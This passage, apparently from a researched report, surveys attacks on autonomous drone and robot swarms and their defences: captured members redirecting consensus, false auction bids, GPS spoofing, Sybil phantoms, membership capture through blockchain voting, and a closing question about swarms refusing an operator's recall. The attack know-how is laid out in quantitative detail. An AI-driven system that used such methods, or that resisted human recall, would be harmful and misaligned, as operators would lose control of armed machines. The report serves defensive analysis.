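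The same would happen if the drones searching the valley for a missing walker used W-MSR to agree on the centre of their search. A drone that spotted footprints beyond the ridge could broadcast a new centre, but its neighbours could not tell the discovery from an attack.

Usevitch and Panagou (2018), in *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values*, studied how such a swarm could still accept new orders. Some members act as leaders by holding the new value, but the other members don't know which ones are leaders and treat their values like anyone else's. Usevitch and Panagou proved that the swarm needs at least F+1 leaders to guarantee that it will move to any value the operator chooses. With F or fewer, the other members could discard all the leaders' values, as in the example.

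Two leaders are enough to move the four drones. If the operator sends 90 to two of them, each of the others receives two values above its own and can discard only one, so it averages 15, 15 and 90 and turns to 40. It then turns to 56.7, then to 67.8, and continues towards 90.

In a larger or sparser network, F+1 leaders may not be enough, because some followers may have too few links to them. An intruder may also have captured some of the leaders, or some followers that then keep the old value. Usevitch and Panagou therefore use the stronger condition that in any group of followers, at least one must have 2F+1 neighbours outside the group. The order can then spread outwards, as followers next to the leaders turn first and help to turn those further away. At each stage, up to F of the 2F+1 outside neighbours may be captured and the follower may discard the values of F more, but at least one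 value remains to pull it towards the order.

This takes at least 2F+1 leaders, so a swarm needs seven to withstand three captured neighbours. If the designers can secure the leaders well enough to rule out their capture, F+1 may be enough, which here is four.

The 2018 paper tested the method in simulated networks of 30 members that had to agree on a number such as an altitude. Three of the seven leaders misbehaved. The honest members still reached the value that the other four leaders held, even though it lay outside the members' starting range. In another test, they followed the honest leaders' value as it changed from 30 to −20 and then to 0, while the compromised leaders sent values that grew without limit. *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values in Time-Varying Graphs* (Usevitch and Panagou, 2019) extended the method to networks whose links come and go, by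 letting each member use the latest value it has received from each neighbour within a set period.

These simulations modelled the exchange of numbers over a network, but not drone flight. The guarantee comes from a proof, so the main doubt is whether a real swarm would satisfy the proof's assumptions, above all the limit on the number of captured neighbours.

Requiring several leaders protects the swarm only if the leaders get their orders independently. If one operator's laptop sends the new heading to all seven leaders, an intruder who takes over the laptop controls them all, and the followers, working as designed, will accept the intruder's order. To prevent this, different people could hold the keys for different leaders, and each could check the order before passing it on. The swarm would then be slower to retask, and a few key holders who were asleep or out of contact could block a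 legitimate order.

A simpler option is to keep orders out of the averaging. The operator could broadcast a signed order that every drone obeys, and the drones could use W-MSR only to coordinate their flight. One stubborn member could no longer change the mission, and the operator would need to send only one message. But whoever held the signing key could redirect the whole swarm, so control of the mission would be centralized, though steering would remain distributed.

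### Capturing enough members

The properties that let several leaders retask a swarm also help an intruder who captures several members. Usevitch and Panagou pointed this out in 2018, and in 2019 they proved that captured members can bring every honest member of a leaderless swarm to any value, even one far outside the honest members' starting range, if they all broadcast that value and together occupy positions that would have made them effective leaders.

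In the four-drone example, two captured drones are enough to do this when F is 1. In general, an intruder needs at least F+1 captured drones to be sure of moving an agreed swarm to a new value, and 2F+1 in the right positions always succeed.

These numbers don't have to grow with the swarm. In the ring-like network where each drone receives from 13 others, seven captured drones close together in the order, or 0.7% of the members, could eventually redirect a swarm of 1,000, although the false value would take longer to spread.

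Choosing the right seven drones is harder than capturing any seven. But Pirani and colleagues stress that an attacker, unlike a random fault, can study a network and target its weak points. Usevitch and Panagou left finding every dangerous combination of members to future work, so designers may not know which drones most need protection.

Part of Scharre's claim therefore still holds if the swarm uses W-MSR. An intruder with one ordinary drone can no longer redirect the whole swarm, and has to capture several that can work together. Raising F makes this harder, but it also requires more links and more leaders for every lawful order. No feasible value of F helps if an intruder can exploit a fault in the software all the drones share.

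### Dividing tasks by auction

Drones can use an auction to decide which of them should search which strip of the valley. Averaging can't settle this, because the drones need different answers. RISE's drones in the OFFSET trials sent their bids to a central program, which picked the winners. The consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which Choi, Brunet and How published in 2009, works without a central program. Each drone keeps its own record of the highest bid for every task and compares it with its neighbours' records.

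The algorithm alternates between two phases. In the first, each drone builds a "bundle", an ordered list of the tasks it wants, without communicating. It starts with the task that scores highest for it, given its position and equipment, then keeps adding whichever task improves its route the most, up to a set limit. Different drones often choose the same tasks. In the second phase, they exchange their bid records, and the highest bid for each task wins. A drone that has lost a task removes it from its bundle, along with every task it added afterwards, because it scored those assuming it would do the lost one. The drones then repeat both phases until nothing changes.

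The simplest version gives each drone only one task. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, a 2026 benchmark, describes its rule: *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) has each robot bid for the best target on which it can beat the highest bid in its own records. Suppose three drones, A, B and C, have these scores for three tasks:

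| Drone | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Drones A and B both bid on task 1, and C bids on task 3. When they compare records, A's bid of 9 beats B's bid of 8, so B loses task 1. B can't beat C's bid of 6 on task 3, but task 2 has no bids, so B takes it with a bid of 7. The total score is 22, which is higher than any other division of these tasks would give.

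An auction does not always find the best division. If A scored 10 and 9 on two tasks and B scored 9 and 0, A would win the first task and leave B with one it could not do, for a total of 10. Swapping the tasks would have scored 18. However, CBBA's result is worth at least half of the best possible one, according to *Tracking mulitple targets with multiple radars using Distributed Auctions* (2023). CBBA can also handle drones having different information about their surroundings, according to *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026).

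### A false bid

These results assume that the bids are honest. Suppose an intruder has captured C, which now bids 100 for task 1. A and B have no record of C's true score, so they accept the bid and look for other tasks. Both prefer task 2, and B wins it with 7 against A's 6, which leaves A with task 3. The true scores are now 4 for C on task 1, 7 for B on task 2 and 2 for A on task 3, a total of 13 instead of 22.

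The guarantee of at least half no longer applies either. If C had been unable to do task 1 and A unable to do task 3, the same false bid would have cut the total from 22 to 7.

Discarding extreme values, as W-MSR does, would not solve the problem, because an auction is supposed to find the highest bid. A rule that discarded that bid would often exclude the best drone for the job. A limit on bids would not help much either, because C could beat A by bidding 9.1 instead of 100, and 9.1 might be a believable score.

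The other drones would have to check the bid against something C did not control. If scores depended mainly on distance, a neighbour that could see C with its camera could estimate what C ought to bid. The swarm could also reassign the task if C had not finished it in a reasonable time, but the delay might matter a great deal to a missing walker.

A captured drone could do more damage with bundles, because one false bid can affect several tasks. If the captured drone, C, outbids A on the first task in A's bundle, A has to give up the whole bundle and start again. C could delay the final agreement by making a new false bid after each round. It could also claim as many tasks as the rules allowed and do none of them.

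False bids in other drones' names could be worse still. In the 2026 benchmark, robots pass on bids they have heard from others. If A and B could communicate only through C, C could tell each that the other had bid 100 for task 1, and both would then leave the task alone. Signed bids would prevent this, because C would not have A's or B's key, but C could still lie about its own score.

Yet the captured drone has less power in an auction than in plain averaging. It can take tasks and waste them, and it can push another drone towards a particular task by outbidding it on the rest. This can disrupt the whole swarm, but it cannot send A or B anywhere that is not on the list. On this point, Scharre's claim holds up better for auctions than for averaging.

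### Who writes the list

To redirect the whole swarm, an intruder would do better to change the task list, such as the one the Cornell drones shared. The drones would then bid for the new tasks as usual, and the intruder would not need to submit a false bid.

In some swarms, such as the search-and-rescue design, drones can add tasks they discover to the task list. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) identifies tasks that appear or change during a mission as a major difficulty for CBBA.

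But letting members add tasks gives a captured drone a power it didn't have in the auction. The drone could report 20 sets of footprints in the wrong valley and mark them all as urgent. If the other drones' scores took urgency into account, they would bid honestly, divide the false tasks efficiently and leave the walker behind. The designers could require a second drone to confirm each report with its own camera before the task joined the list, but a drone that had found real footprints would then have to wait for another to reach it.

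## Simulated attacks on leaderless swarms

A captured drone can send its neighbours a false heading, bid or position. Flocking rules make each drone keep away from close neighbours and, in many versions, move towards distant ones, so a captured drone can make its neighbours move by reporting false positions. Several research groups have used simulations to measure how much an attacker could gain from this.

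### Deceiving one drone to endanger another

Civilian GPS signals carry no authentication, so an attacker can imitate them with a transmitter and make a drone report a false position without capturing it. This is called spoofing. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, simulated swarms in which spoofing one drone made a different one crash. They call these weaknesses swarm propagation vulnerabilities.

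Suppose five drones are approaching a tower, and drone 5 is about to pass it on the left. The attacker makes drone 4, on the right of the group, drift further right. Drone 5's rules pull it towards drone 4 to keep the group together. If that pull is stronger than the push away from the tower, drone 5 hits the tower. Drone 4 flies on undamaged, so it may not attract suspicion.

Yao and colleagues tested two flocking algorithms. One was a version of the algorithm that Vásárhelyi and colleagues had flown with 30 real drones, with an added rule that draws distant drones together. The other, Olfati-Saber, dates from 2002 and treats neighbours and obstacles as sources of attraction and repulsion. The researchers ran 100 missions for each combination of swarm size and false shift in position. No drones collided in missions without an attack. They counted an attack as successful if a drone other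 than the spoofed one collided or got stuck.

Two programs, SwarmFuzzGraph and SwarmFuzzBinary, search for such attacks so that designers can find the weaknesses before a real mission. SwarmFuzzGraph estimates how strongly each drone influences the others and tries deceiving the most influential ones first. SwarmFuzzBinary checks, for every pair of drones, whether deceiving one changes which side of an obstacle the other passes on.

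SwarmFuzzGraph found a successful attack in 48.8% of missions with Vásárhelyi's algorithm but in none with Olfati-Saber's, partly because its estimates of influence did not suit the layout of the Olfati-Saber swarm. SwarmFuzzBinary found one in 60.2% of missions with Vásárhelyi's algorithm and 86.5% with Olfati-Saber's.

| Program and algorithm | False shift | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
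| SwarmFuzzGraph, Vásárhelyi | 5 metres | 21% | 36% | 54% |
| SwarmFuzzGraph, Vásárhelyi | 10 metres | 49% | 59% | 74% |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Vásárhelyi | 5 metres | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Vásárhelyi | 10 metres | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Olfati-Saber | 5 metres | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Olfati-Saber | 10 metres | 75% | 99% | 100% |

Larger swarms were more vulnerable. Yao and colleagues attribute this to crowding, because the drones started in the same limited area regardless of swarm size, so a large swarm with plenty of space might be safer than these results suggest. A larger swarm also offers more pairs to attack, since 15 drones form 210 combinations of deceived drone and victim and five form only 20. The results for the two algorithms are not directly comparable, because one swarm had to pass a single obstacle and the other flew among 14.

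Authenticating messages would not stop this attack, because the spoofed drone miscalculates its own position and sends it with valid keys. Most detectors designed for single drones ignore shifts of less than 10 metres, which they cannot distinguish from ordinary GPS error. Wang, Yang and colleagues propose in *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) that drones also measure the distances between them directly. If two drones report positions 20 metres apart but measure a distance of 28 metres, at least one position is wrong, and distances to other neighbours can help show which.

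The attacker in these simulations disrupted the swarm by making one or two drones crash or stall, but did not send any of them to a new destination. The attacker also had to know the swarm's route, its algorithm and the location of an obstacle. The simulated drones relied entirely on GPS to avoid collisions, whereas a real drone with a camera might have seen the obstacle.

### Herding the guards

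Attackers can also influence a swarm by flying their own drones among its members. Wolf, Cooley and Borowczak tested this at the University of Wyoming in *Adversarial Impacts on Autonomous Decentralized Lightweight Swarms* (2020), using simulated drones that guard a target by circling it. Each guard follows two rules. It stays within a set range of distances from the target, and it moves away from its nearest neighbour at an angle, which spreads the guards around the ring and keeps them rotating. The guards exchange no messages, so an intruder has no radio link to break into, but the guards also can't check whether a neighbour belongs to the swarm.

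The intruders followed the same rules as the guards, except that they kept away from one another but not from the guards. As the intruders spread out along the ring, the guards moved away from them and bunched up, leaving a gap.

Wolf and colleagues ran 3,024 set-ups three times each, with eight to 64 guards and two to eight intruders. They measured the largest gap as a share of the ring. With two intruders, this gap averaged 23.5% of the ring when there were eight guards, but only 6.5% when there were 64. Increasing the intruders to eight against 64 guards raised the average only to 7.8%.

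Some of the 23.5% gap may be ordinary spacing, because eight evenly spaced guards are already 12.5% of the ring apart. With 64 guards, the normal spacing is about 1.6%. Two intruders produced a gap about twice the normal spacing in the small swarm and four times in the large one, though the large swarm still left less of the target exposed.

In one setting, the guards moved twice as far to avoid a neighbour as they did to correct their distance from the target, and this kept the intruders from ever opening a gap. Packing the guards more tightly also helped, but could cause collisions, which the simulation did not record. Real intruders might also crash into the guards, since the simulated intruders did not check whether the space ahead was empty.

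The intruders moved the guards out of position without changing their task. This is close to what Scharre calls trapping, because the guards kept following their own rules and circling the same target. A gap in the ring might be enough for an attacker to reach that target, but moving the whole ring elsewhere would have required changing the target's location in the guards' instructions.

### One robot posing as several

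A hacked robot can gain more influence by broadcasting under several identities, which researchers call a Sybil attack. Its neighbours then respond to robots that exist only as radio messages. This is a problem for W-MSR, which protects a swarm against a set number of bad members but cannot detect when several identities belong to the same robot.

In *Crowd Vetting*, Mallmann-Trenn, Cavorsi and Gil (2020) simulated a network of 12 robots and two phantoms, in which the robots used W-MSR to agree on the position of a stationary target. The phantoms' links made the network look robust enough to withstand one bad member, though the real network could not withstand any. The robots discarded one phantom's values but followed the other's, so the position they agreed on moved steadily away from the target. The simulation did not include the robots' movement, but if they had gathered around that position,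 the phantoms would have redirected all 12.

In another simulation, 13 robots followed a moving target until three of them turned hostile. Each attacker created a phantom near an honest robot. The flocking rule pushes robots apart more strongly the closer they appear to be, so the attackers could drive the honest robots back and let the target escape. The attack would have displaced the flock and ended its mission without giving it a new one.

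The researchers' defence, crowd vetting, relies on the fact that messages from a robot and its phantoms come from the same transmitter. Each robot examines the physical characteristics of the signals it receives and gives every message a score between 0 (likely a phantom) and 1 (likely a genuine sender). After several rounds of messages, it provisionally trusts senders with an average score of at least 0.5.

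The robots then compare their opinions. Suppose robot 1 wrongly trusts phantom 3, but robots 2 and 4 do not. Because robot 1 trusts robots 2 and 4, it counts their two votes against its own and rejects the phantom.

Sharing opinions makes the vetting faster. In one test, the swarm contained ten phantoms or phantom-creating robots for every honest robot. With ten honest robots, crowd vetting needed ten rounds to reach at least an even chance of getting every verdict right, while robots relying only on their own scores needed 22. With 1,000 honest robots, crowd vetting needed six rounds instead of 43, because each robot had more neighbours to consult.

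Crowd vetting also saved the chase. The honest robots rejected the phantoms, flew around the three hostile robots and kept following the target. But the attackers in this simulation pushed slowly. Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues also calculated the shortest time in which an attack could push the flock out of range:

shortest time = (robots' top speed − target's speed) / (k × (robots' top speed + target's speed))

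Here k is the strength of each robot's pull towards the target. In the simulation, k was 3, the target moved at 2 metres per second and the robots could reach 4.5 metres per second. These values give a time of about 0.13 seconds. Robots that broadcast ten times a second, as the 100 drones in the traffic experiment did, would complete only one round in that time. A fast attack might therefore succeed before the vetting finished.

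The defence also assumes that the signal scores are right more often than not. It does not catch a hacked robot that uses only its own identity. If such robots outnumber the honest neighbours that two robots share, an honest robot can only guess which robots to trust.

Giving each robot its own key would make phantoms much harder to create, because a hacked robot would hold only one. But Wang and colleagues point out that checking identities only when drones join a swarm does not protect it from drones captured later. They suggest also giving members small test tasks, such as flying quickly to a specified place, and comparing their arrival times and positions with the expected values.

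### Containing a hijacked drone

A swarm that has identified a hijacked member may be able to restrain it by exploiting its collision avoidance. Petruzziello, Fioravanti and Oliva (2026), in *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages*, consider a drone with two layers of control. The hijacker controls the upper layer, which chooses where the drone goes, but cannot switch off the lower layer, which automatically moves it away from other drones. The rest of the swarm can therefore push the drone by flying near it.

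In one simulation, five defenders kept a hijacked drone inside a moving circle with a radius of 1.15 units. At each step the hijacker could command a move of up to 0.07 units. If the drone was 1.10 units from the centre, a full move outwards would take it to 1.17, so the defenders had to position themselves to push it back by at least 0.02. They had to choose their positions before they knew the hijacker's command, so they had to plan for the worst one.

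The defenders can do this without a central planner by sharing estimates of their combined push. Petruzziello and colleagues proved that the defenders' average performance approaches that of a central planner over time, as long as the best positions do not change too quickly and the defenders' estimation errors stay small. Their simulation was two-dimensional, and the defenders could move almost three times as far per step as the hijacker could command.

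The method can also steer the drone to a chosen place, so an attacker with enough aircraft could use it to direct an honest drone to some extent without breaking into it. But the simulation used five defenders to control one drone, and moving a whole swarm this way could take far more aircraft than the swarm contains.

The main weakness is the assumption that collision avoidance still works after a drone is hijacked. An intruder who can replace all the drone's software could remove it. Safeguards can also fail because of existing faults. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) reports 105 logic flaws in the open-source autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot. In eight of them, the software did not properly apply safeguards such as geofences. Designers would need to test whether the lower layer is independent.

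### Copying a false report

Attackers can also corrupt the reports a swarm sends its operators. In *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 500 drones that repeatedly reported to a ground station whether, for instance, a target was present. Honest drones sometimes made mistakes. They also tended to imitate their neighbours, so they could report the opposite of what their own sensors detected. The attackers exploited this with false reports for the honest drones to copy.

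In this model, the share of honest drones that eventually report the opposite of what they detect is approximately:

share = 1/2 + c × b × (p − 1/2) / (1 + b − c)

Here b is the number of attackers per honest drone, p is the probability that an attacker reverses its report, and c is (1 − 2e)², where e is the sensors' error rate. Suppose the sensors are wrong 10% of the time, there is one attacker for every two honest drones, and the attackers reverse 80% of their reports. Then c is 0.64, and about 61% of the honest drones end up misreporting.

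The formula implies that most honest drones will misreport whenever attackers lie more than half the time, even if there are very few attackers. But it also implies that exactly half of the honest drones will misreport when there are no attackers. Imitation alone makes the honest reports useless to a majority vote, so even a few attackers can make the majority wrong. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that this comes from their model of imitation and is not a general defect of shared sensing. A swarm whose drones report their own readings without copying others would not have this problem.

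When attackers reversed 80% of their reports, majority voting failed within about two rounds, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. Methods that gave more weight to reputable drones failed too, because drones gained reputation by agreeing with the false majority. When attackers reversed only 30% of their reports, all these methods were more than 99% accurate.

Ren and colleagues' method predicts how far the misreporting has spread and interprets the reports accordingly. If it predicts that most drones are misreporting, it can treat a majority for "no target" as evidence of a target. It was at least 99.9% accurate against the stronger attack. It needs estimates of the number of attackers and how often they send false reports, but it was still more than 99% accurate in a test with both estimates off by 20%.

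The attackers corrupted the whole swarm's report without steering any drones, but they could still redirect the drones indirectly. If the swarm falsely reported a missing walker in the next valley, the operator might send every drone there with a genuine order.

### From simulation to flight

*Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues, 2025) describes outdoor flights of ten drones that each responded to only two neighbours at a time. When an intruder drone approached, the flock turned together and spread out, then regained a common direction within seconds. The flights tested how the flock recovered from an intruder that the drones had a rule for avoiding and that did not pose as a member.

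The researchers also varied how strongly the drones matched their neighbours' direction. In simulation, the flock changed from loose to aligned flight at settings of about 0.05 to 0.075, but outdoors it changed at 0.1 to 0.2. Verdoucq and colleagues think their simplified model of the drones caused most of this shift. They attribute the greater variation outdoors to radio delays, transmission errors and wind, which the simulation omitted. The setting that protected the Wyoming guards might also need to change in real flight.

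With real radios, a delayed position report might spoil the timing of a spoofing attack. But lost messages would also slow crowd vetting, a defense that assumes all the robots exchange messages in synchronized rounds.

None of the simulated attacks included a person who could intervene. The crew guarding a building might see a gap open in the ring of drones and send more to fill it. They could do much less about a spoofing attack that steered one drone into a tower, because they would have only seconds to notice it and might be watching a different drone.

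## Robot swarms that vote on who belongs

Most defences for leaderless swarms work only while the number of hostile members stays below some limit. W-MSR can withstand a set number of captured drones, and crowd vetting can fail once hacked robots outnumber honest ones. Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* that methods that examine only the data robots share require hostile robots to be in the minority. If 11 drones report a clear valley and nine report a fire, the messages alone don't reveal which group is lying.

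An intruder who can't capture half of a 20-drone swarm might therefore enrol 21 more drones. Whoever decides which drones may join has some control over the swarm, even without giving it orders.

Evidence other than the content of messages can relax the limit. Kaminsky and colleagues had eight small ground robots agree on a heading. Three were hostile and each posed as two extra robots, so five honest robots faced nine hostile identities. As in crowd vetting, the honest robots used radio signals to detect these phantoms, here by measuring the directions the signals came from. They ignored each sender until repeated measurements showed it was probably genuine.

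In 35 trials, this method never accepted a hostile message, though it needed about 40 measurements per link before it trusted all the honest robots. An earlier method, which could trust senders before it had enough evidence, let in about 70 hostile messages per trial, and the robots' headings always ended up outside the range of the honest ones. The new method assumes that the same links are hostile throughout, so it does not cover a drone captured halfway through a mission. Like crowd vetting, checking signal directions fails to detect hostile robots that use only one identity each.

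### A record that no robot can alter alone

Researchers at the Université Libre de Bruxelles have tried to let swarms manage their own membership with a blockchain, a shared record of which every robot holds a copy. Robots add entries in batches called blocks, and each block contains a code calculated from the previous block. If one robot changed an old entry, the codes would no longer match and the others would reject its copy.

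Bitcoin's computers compete to add blocks, which uses more electricity than small robots can supply. The Brussels robots use a list of authorized signers instead. After adding a block, a signer has to wait while others add theirs. With 24 signers, at least 13 have to take part for the record to keep growing, so a minority cannot extend its own version for long.

The record can also contain a program, called a smart contract. Every robot runs it on the same entries and gets the same result, so the swarm can count votes without a central computer.

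### Paying to send a report

In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) tested the idea on up to 24 real robots. The robots drove at random over black and white tiles and had to agree on what share of the tiles was white, which was 25%. In the main experiments, the bad robots always reported 0%, as a robot stuck on a black tile might.

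Each report cost a robot 40 tokens, which existed only on the blockchain. The smart contract gave every robot 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so these payments became steadily less frequent. When the contract had received as many reports as there were robots, it averaged them. In later rounds it rejected any report too far from the current average. Robots with accepted reports got their 40 tokens back and shared the tokens from the rejected ones. If the contract rejected three of 16 reports, the other 13 robots would share 120 tokens, or about nine each. A robot that kept sending bad reports soon had too few tokens to send more.

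Strobel and colleagues say that the contract rejected reports more than 20 percentage points from the average, but a later study by the same laboratory gives the limit as 10. The results fit 10 better. If nine of 24 robots falsely report 0% and the rest honestly report 25%, the first average is about 15.6%. The contract would accept every report with a limit of 20, but would reject only the false ones with a limit of 10.

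The real swarm's median error was 0.6 percentage points with no bad robots and stayed below 2.2 points with nine bad robots out of 24. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them bad, the median error stayed below 3 points. In ten-hour simulations, each bad robot sent about five reports in the first hour and almost none afterwards. The scheme could also penalize honest robots. In one run, two of them earned far fewer tokens than the rest because their early reports were inaccurate.

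In all these experiments, the bad robots were a minority and no robot could join after the start. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that the blockchain itself can no longer be trusted if an attacker controls more than half of the robots.

### Voting robots out

*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which robots could join a swarm while it was running. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group that makes decisions through smart contracts. The robots voted on removals but not on admissions. A preset rule admitted two or three new robots for each one removed, and in two of the experiments others arrived on a schedule. A newcomer could vote only after sending a set number of reports, either one or ten, without being removed.

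The robots again estimated the share of white tiles. About every eight minutes, they looked for suspicious reports, such as three or more nearly identical ones. If at least half of the swarm, and no fewer than five robots, proposed a removal, the contract opened a vote lasting five blocks. Each eligible robot sent a list of suspects, and the contract removed any robot that appeared on at least half of the lists and had at least five votes.

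Some hostile robots always reported 0%. Subtler ones reported about 9 points below the swarm's average, to stay within the older contract's limit. Both kinds voted to remove the honest robots whose reports were closest to the average.

| Hostile robots at the start | Newcomers | Result when newcomers needed ten reports to vote |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | Three per removal, each with a 50% chance of being hostile | Subtle attackers remained about a third of the swarm, but its error stayed within 5 points |
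| None of 12 | Two per removal and others on a schedule, all hostile | The hostile share rose as high as 80%, then fell below 33% |
| None of 12 | Two per removal and others on a schedule, each with a 50% chance of being hostile | Subtle attackers fell to almost zero, though the swarm also removed some honest robots |

In the second experiment, the swarm recovered from a hostile majority because most of the hostile robots could not vote yet. When newcomers needed only one report, the hostile share reached as much as 100% and stayed high. The attackers voted out honest robots, which also stopped the blockchain, because only the original 12 robots could sign blocks and at least seven had to keep signing. Voting out six would therefore have been enough to prevent any further removals.

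The recovery also depended on a pause in the attack. Zakir and colleagues added no hostile robots in the last 15 minutes of each run, but a real enemy might keep sending them. The researchers repeated the second experiment with real robots, starting with eight and doing one run for each combination of attacker and waiting period. The numbers changed in much the same way as in simulation, but four runs are too few to show how often the defence would fail.

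An attacker with enough votes can win without breaking these rules. Suppose 12 honest robots and 12 hostile newcomers can all vote. Each group can put a robot on half of the 24 lists, which is enough to remove it, so either group can remove the other's members. If a 13th hostile robot gains a vote, the honest robots control only 48% of the lists and can no longer remove anyone by themselves. The hostile robots control the other 52% and can remove the honest robots one by one.

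### Behaving well first

A waiting period works best against attackers that misbehave at once. In *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology*, Pacheco, De Vos and colleagues (2024) studied attackers that wait before misbehaving. They simulated 15 robots that jointly trained a program to predict one another's movements. Each robot paid five tokens to submit its version of the program. The contract combined seven versions at a time and measured how far each was from the previous shared version. Robots whose distances were most typical earned tokens, and the two whose distances were least typical lost tokens.

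Some robots exploited this ranking without doing any training. They took the latest shared version, changed it slightly at random to imitate the next update, and submitted the result. These robots earned more tokens than the honest ones, especially when there were three or more of them. Pacheco and colleagues warn that such robots could start manipulating the program together once they hold most of the tokens, but the researchers did not simulate this.

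How an attacker can use saved-up influence depends on the scheme. In the tile experiment, robots spent tokens for the right to send reports, and the contract still checked each report against the average, so a patient attacker could only nudge the average within the permitted range. In the voting scheme, a robot earns a vote with ten acceptable reports, and nothing checks whether it uses that vote honestly. Zakir and colleagues suggest judging robots on their whole history, but the robots in their experiments looked only at recent reports.

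### Delay, traffic and split swarms

These votes would be too slow for many military decisions. The robots added blocks at least 15 seconds apart, so a five-block vote took at least 75 seconds. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 1.5 kilometres in that time. Strobel and colleagues suggest leaving urgent decisions to individual robots, so each drone would avoid collisions on its own. Shorter intervals would speed up voting, but robots would more often add conflicting blocks before hearing from one another.

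The robots exchanged little data in the tile task. In the simulated swarm of 120 robots, each sent about 2 kilobytes a second on average, or roughly 250 kilobytes a second for the whole swarm. Reports in the training experiment were larger. Each added about 17 kilobytes to the blockchain, which grew to about 100 megabytes in less than an hour and a half. An armed swarm would have to send this traffic over radio links that an enemy might be jamming, and every drone would need to receive it.

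Every robot also carries the full record. Strobel and colleagues note that investigators could reconstruct a mission from a single surviving robot. An enemy who recovered a crashed drone could do the same unless the designers had encrypted the entries.

A split swarm may be unable to vote at all. If 20 drones are all signers and a ridge separates 13 from the other seven, the larger group can keep adding blocks but the smaller one soon has to stop. If the ridge divides them ten and ten, both groups have to stop. *Toychain* (Pacheco, Strobel and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens when separated robots with conflicting records meet again. The robots keep the version with the higher score, which depends on how many blocks it has and who signed them, and drop the other version's conflicting blocks. The reports and votes in the dropped blocks go back into a queue, so a decision that one group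 had treated as final may have to wait for a new block.

A successful vote to expel a hostile drone does not stop it from flying. The contract can instruct the other members to ignore the drone, but its controller can still crash it into them or use it to attack.

### Who issues the identities

Someone has to choose the robots on the first list. In the real-robot tile experiments, a computer outside the swarm detected which robots were switched on and wrote the first block, which contained the list of signers and the smart contract. It did not direct the robots during the experiment. Anyone who broke into that computer could have added hostile signers or changed the rules, and the swarm would have enforced those changes.

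Issuing keys prevents strangers from inventing identities, but whoever issues the keys can still invent them. *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes drones that instead check for physical bodies. In its simulations, eight drones explored a building, but one was hostile and invented up to eight phantom teammates, which claimed unexplored areas and sent false maps. With eight crude phantoms and no defence, the honest drones left an average of 25% of the space unexplored, and 45% in offices.

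Under one defence, each drone ignored an identity until either it had seen the matching drone with its own sensors or two drones it had already seen had vouched for that identity. This restored exploration to more than 99%. However, when two hostile drones worked together, about 1,400 false cells remained in each honest drone's map, compared with about 60 without an attack. Mahesh and colleagues think the hostile drones vouched for each other's fake identities.

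Such checks force an attacker to supply a real drone for every identity, but they cannot show who controls the drone. If one authority can enrol unlimited members, an intruder who takes over that authority can add real drones with genuine keys, have them behave well through the waiting period and then outvote the original members. Voting does not prevent capture in that case, because the intruder can take over the enrolment authority instead of the command post.

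The simplest protection is to fix the membership list before launch and have every drone refuse newcomers. The swarm then cannot replace its losses, and an intruder can still tamper with the list before launch. If the swarm has to accept reinforcements, each new member could need approval from several people with separate keys. Every drone could also store a cap on the number of newcomers, low enough to keep the original members in the majority even after likely losses. Neither safeguard would help if one software update could remove it.

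### Could the swarm refuse a recall?

Zakir and colleagues propose that future swarms could vote on mission goals as well as membership. Voting might let honest drones reject an intruder's order, but they might also reject their operator's, as with W-MSR. Suppose a ranger on foot finds the missing walker, and the operator orders the drones home. None of the drones' cameras has seen the walker, so a swarm that obeys only orders supported by its own data would keep searching. If the recall needed near-unanimous support, a hostile minority could also block it, and a stalled blockchain could prevent the vote.

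Zakir and colleagues propose that people set the rules in advance and keep the right to pause the swarm or demand a manual review. They also suggest delaying any rule change so that a supervisor has time to reject it. This makes sense for a new voting rule, but delaying a recall could be disastrous if armed drones are heading for the wrong target.

Designers could therefore let people recall the drones without a vote. Several people could each hold a key that orders the drones to land at a site already stored in their memory, while a new destination would need signatures from more than one key holder. A thief with one key could end the mission but not choose where the drones went. If the recall message could name the landing site, the thief could send the whole fleet anywhere.
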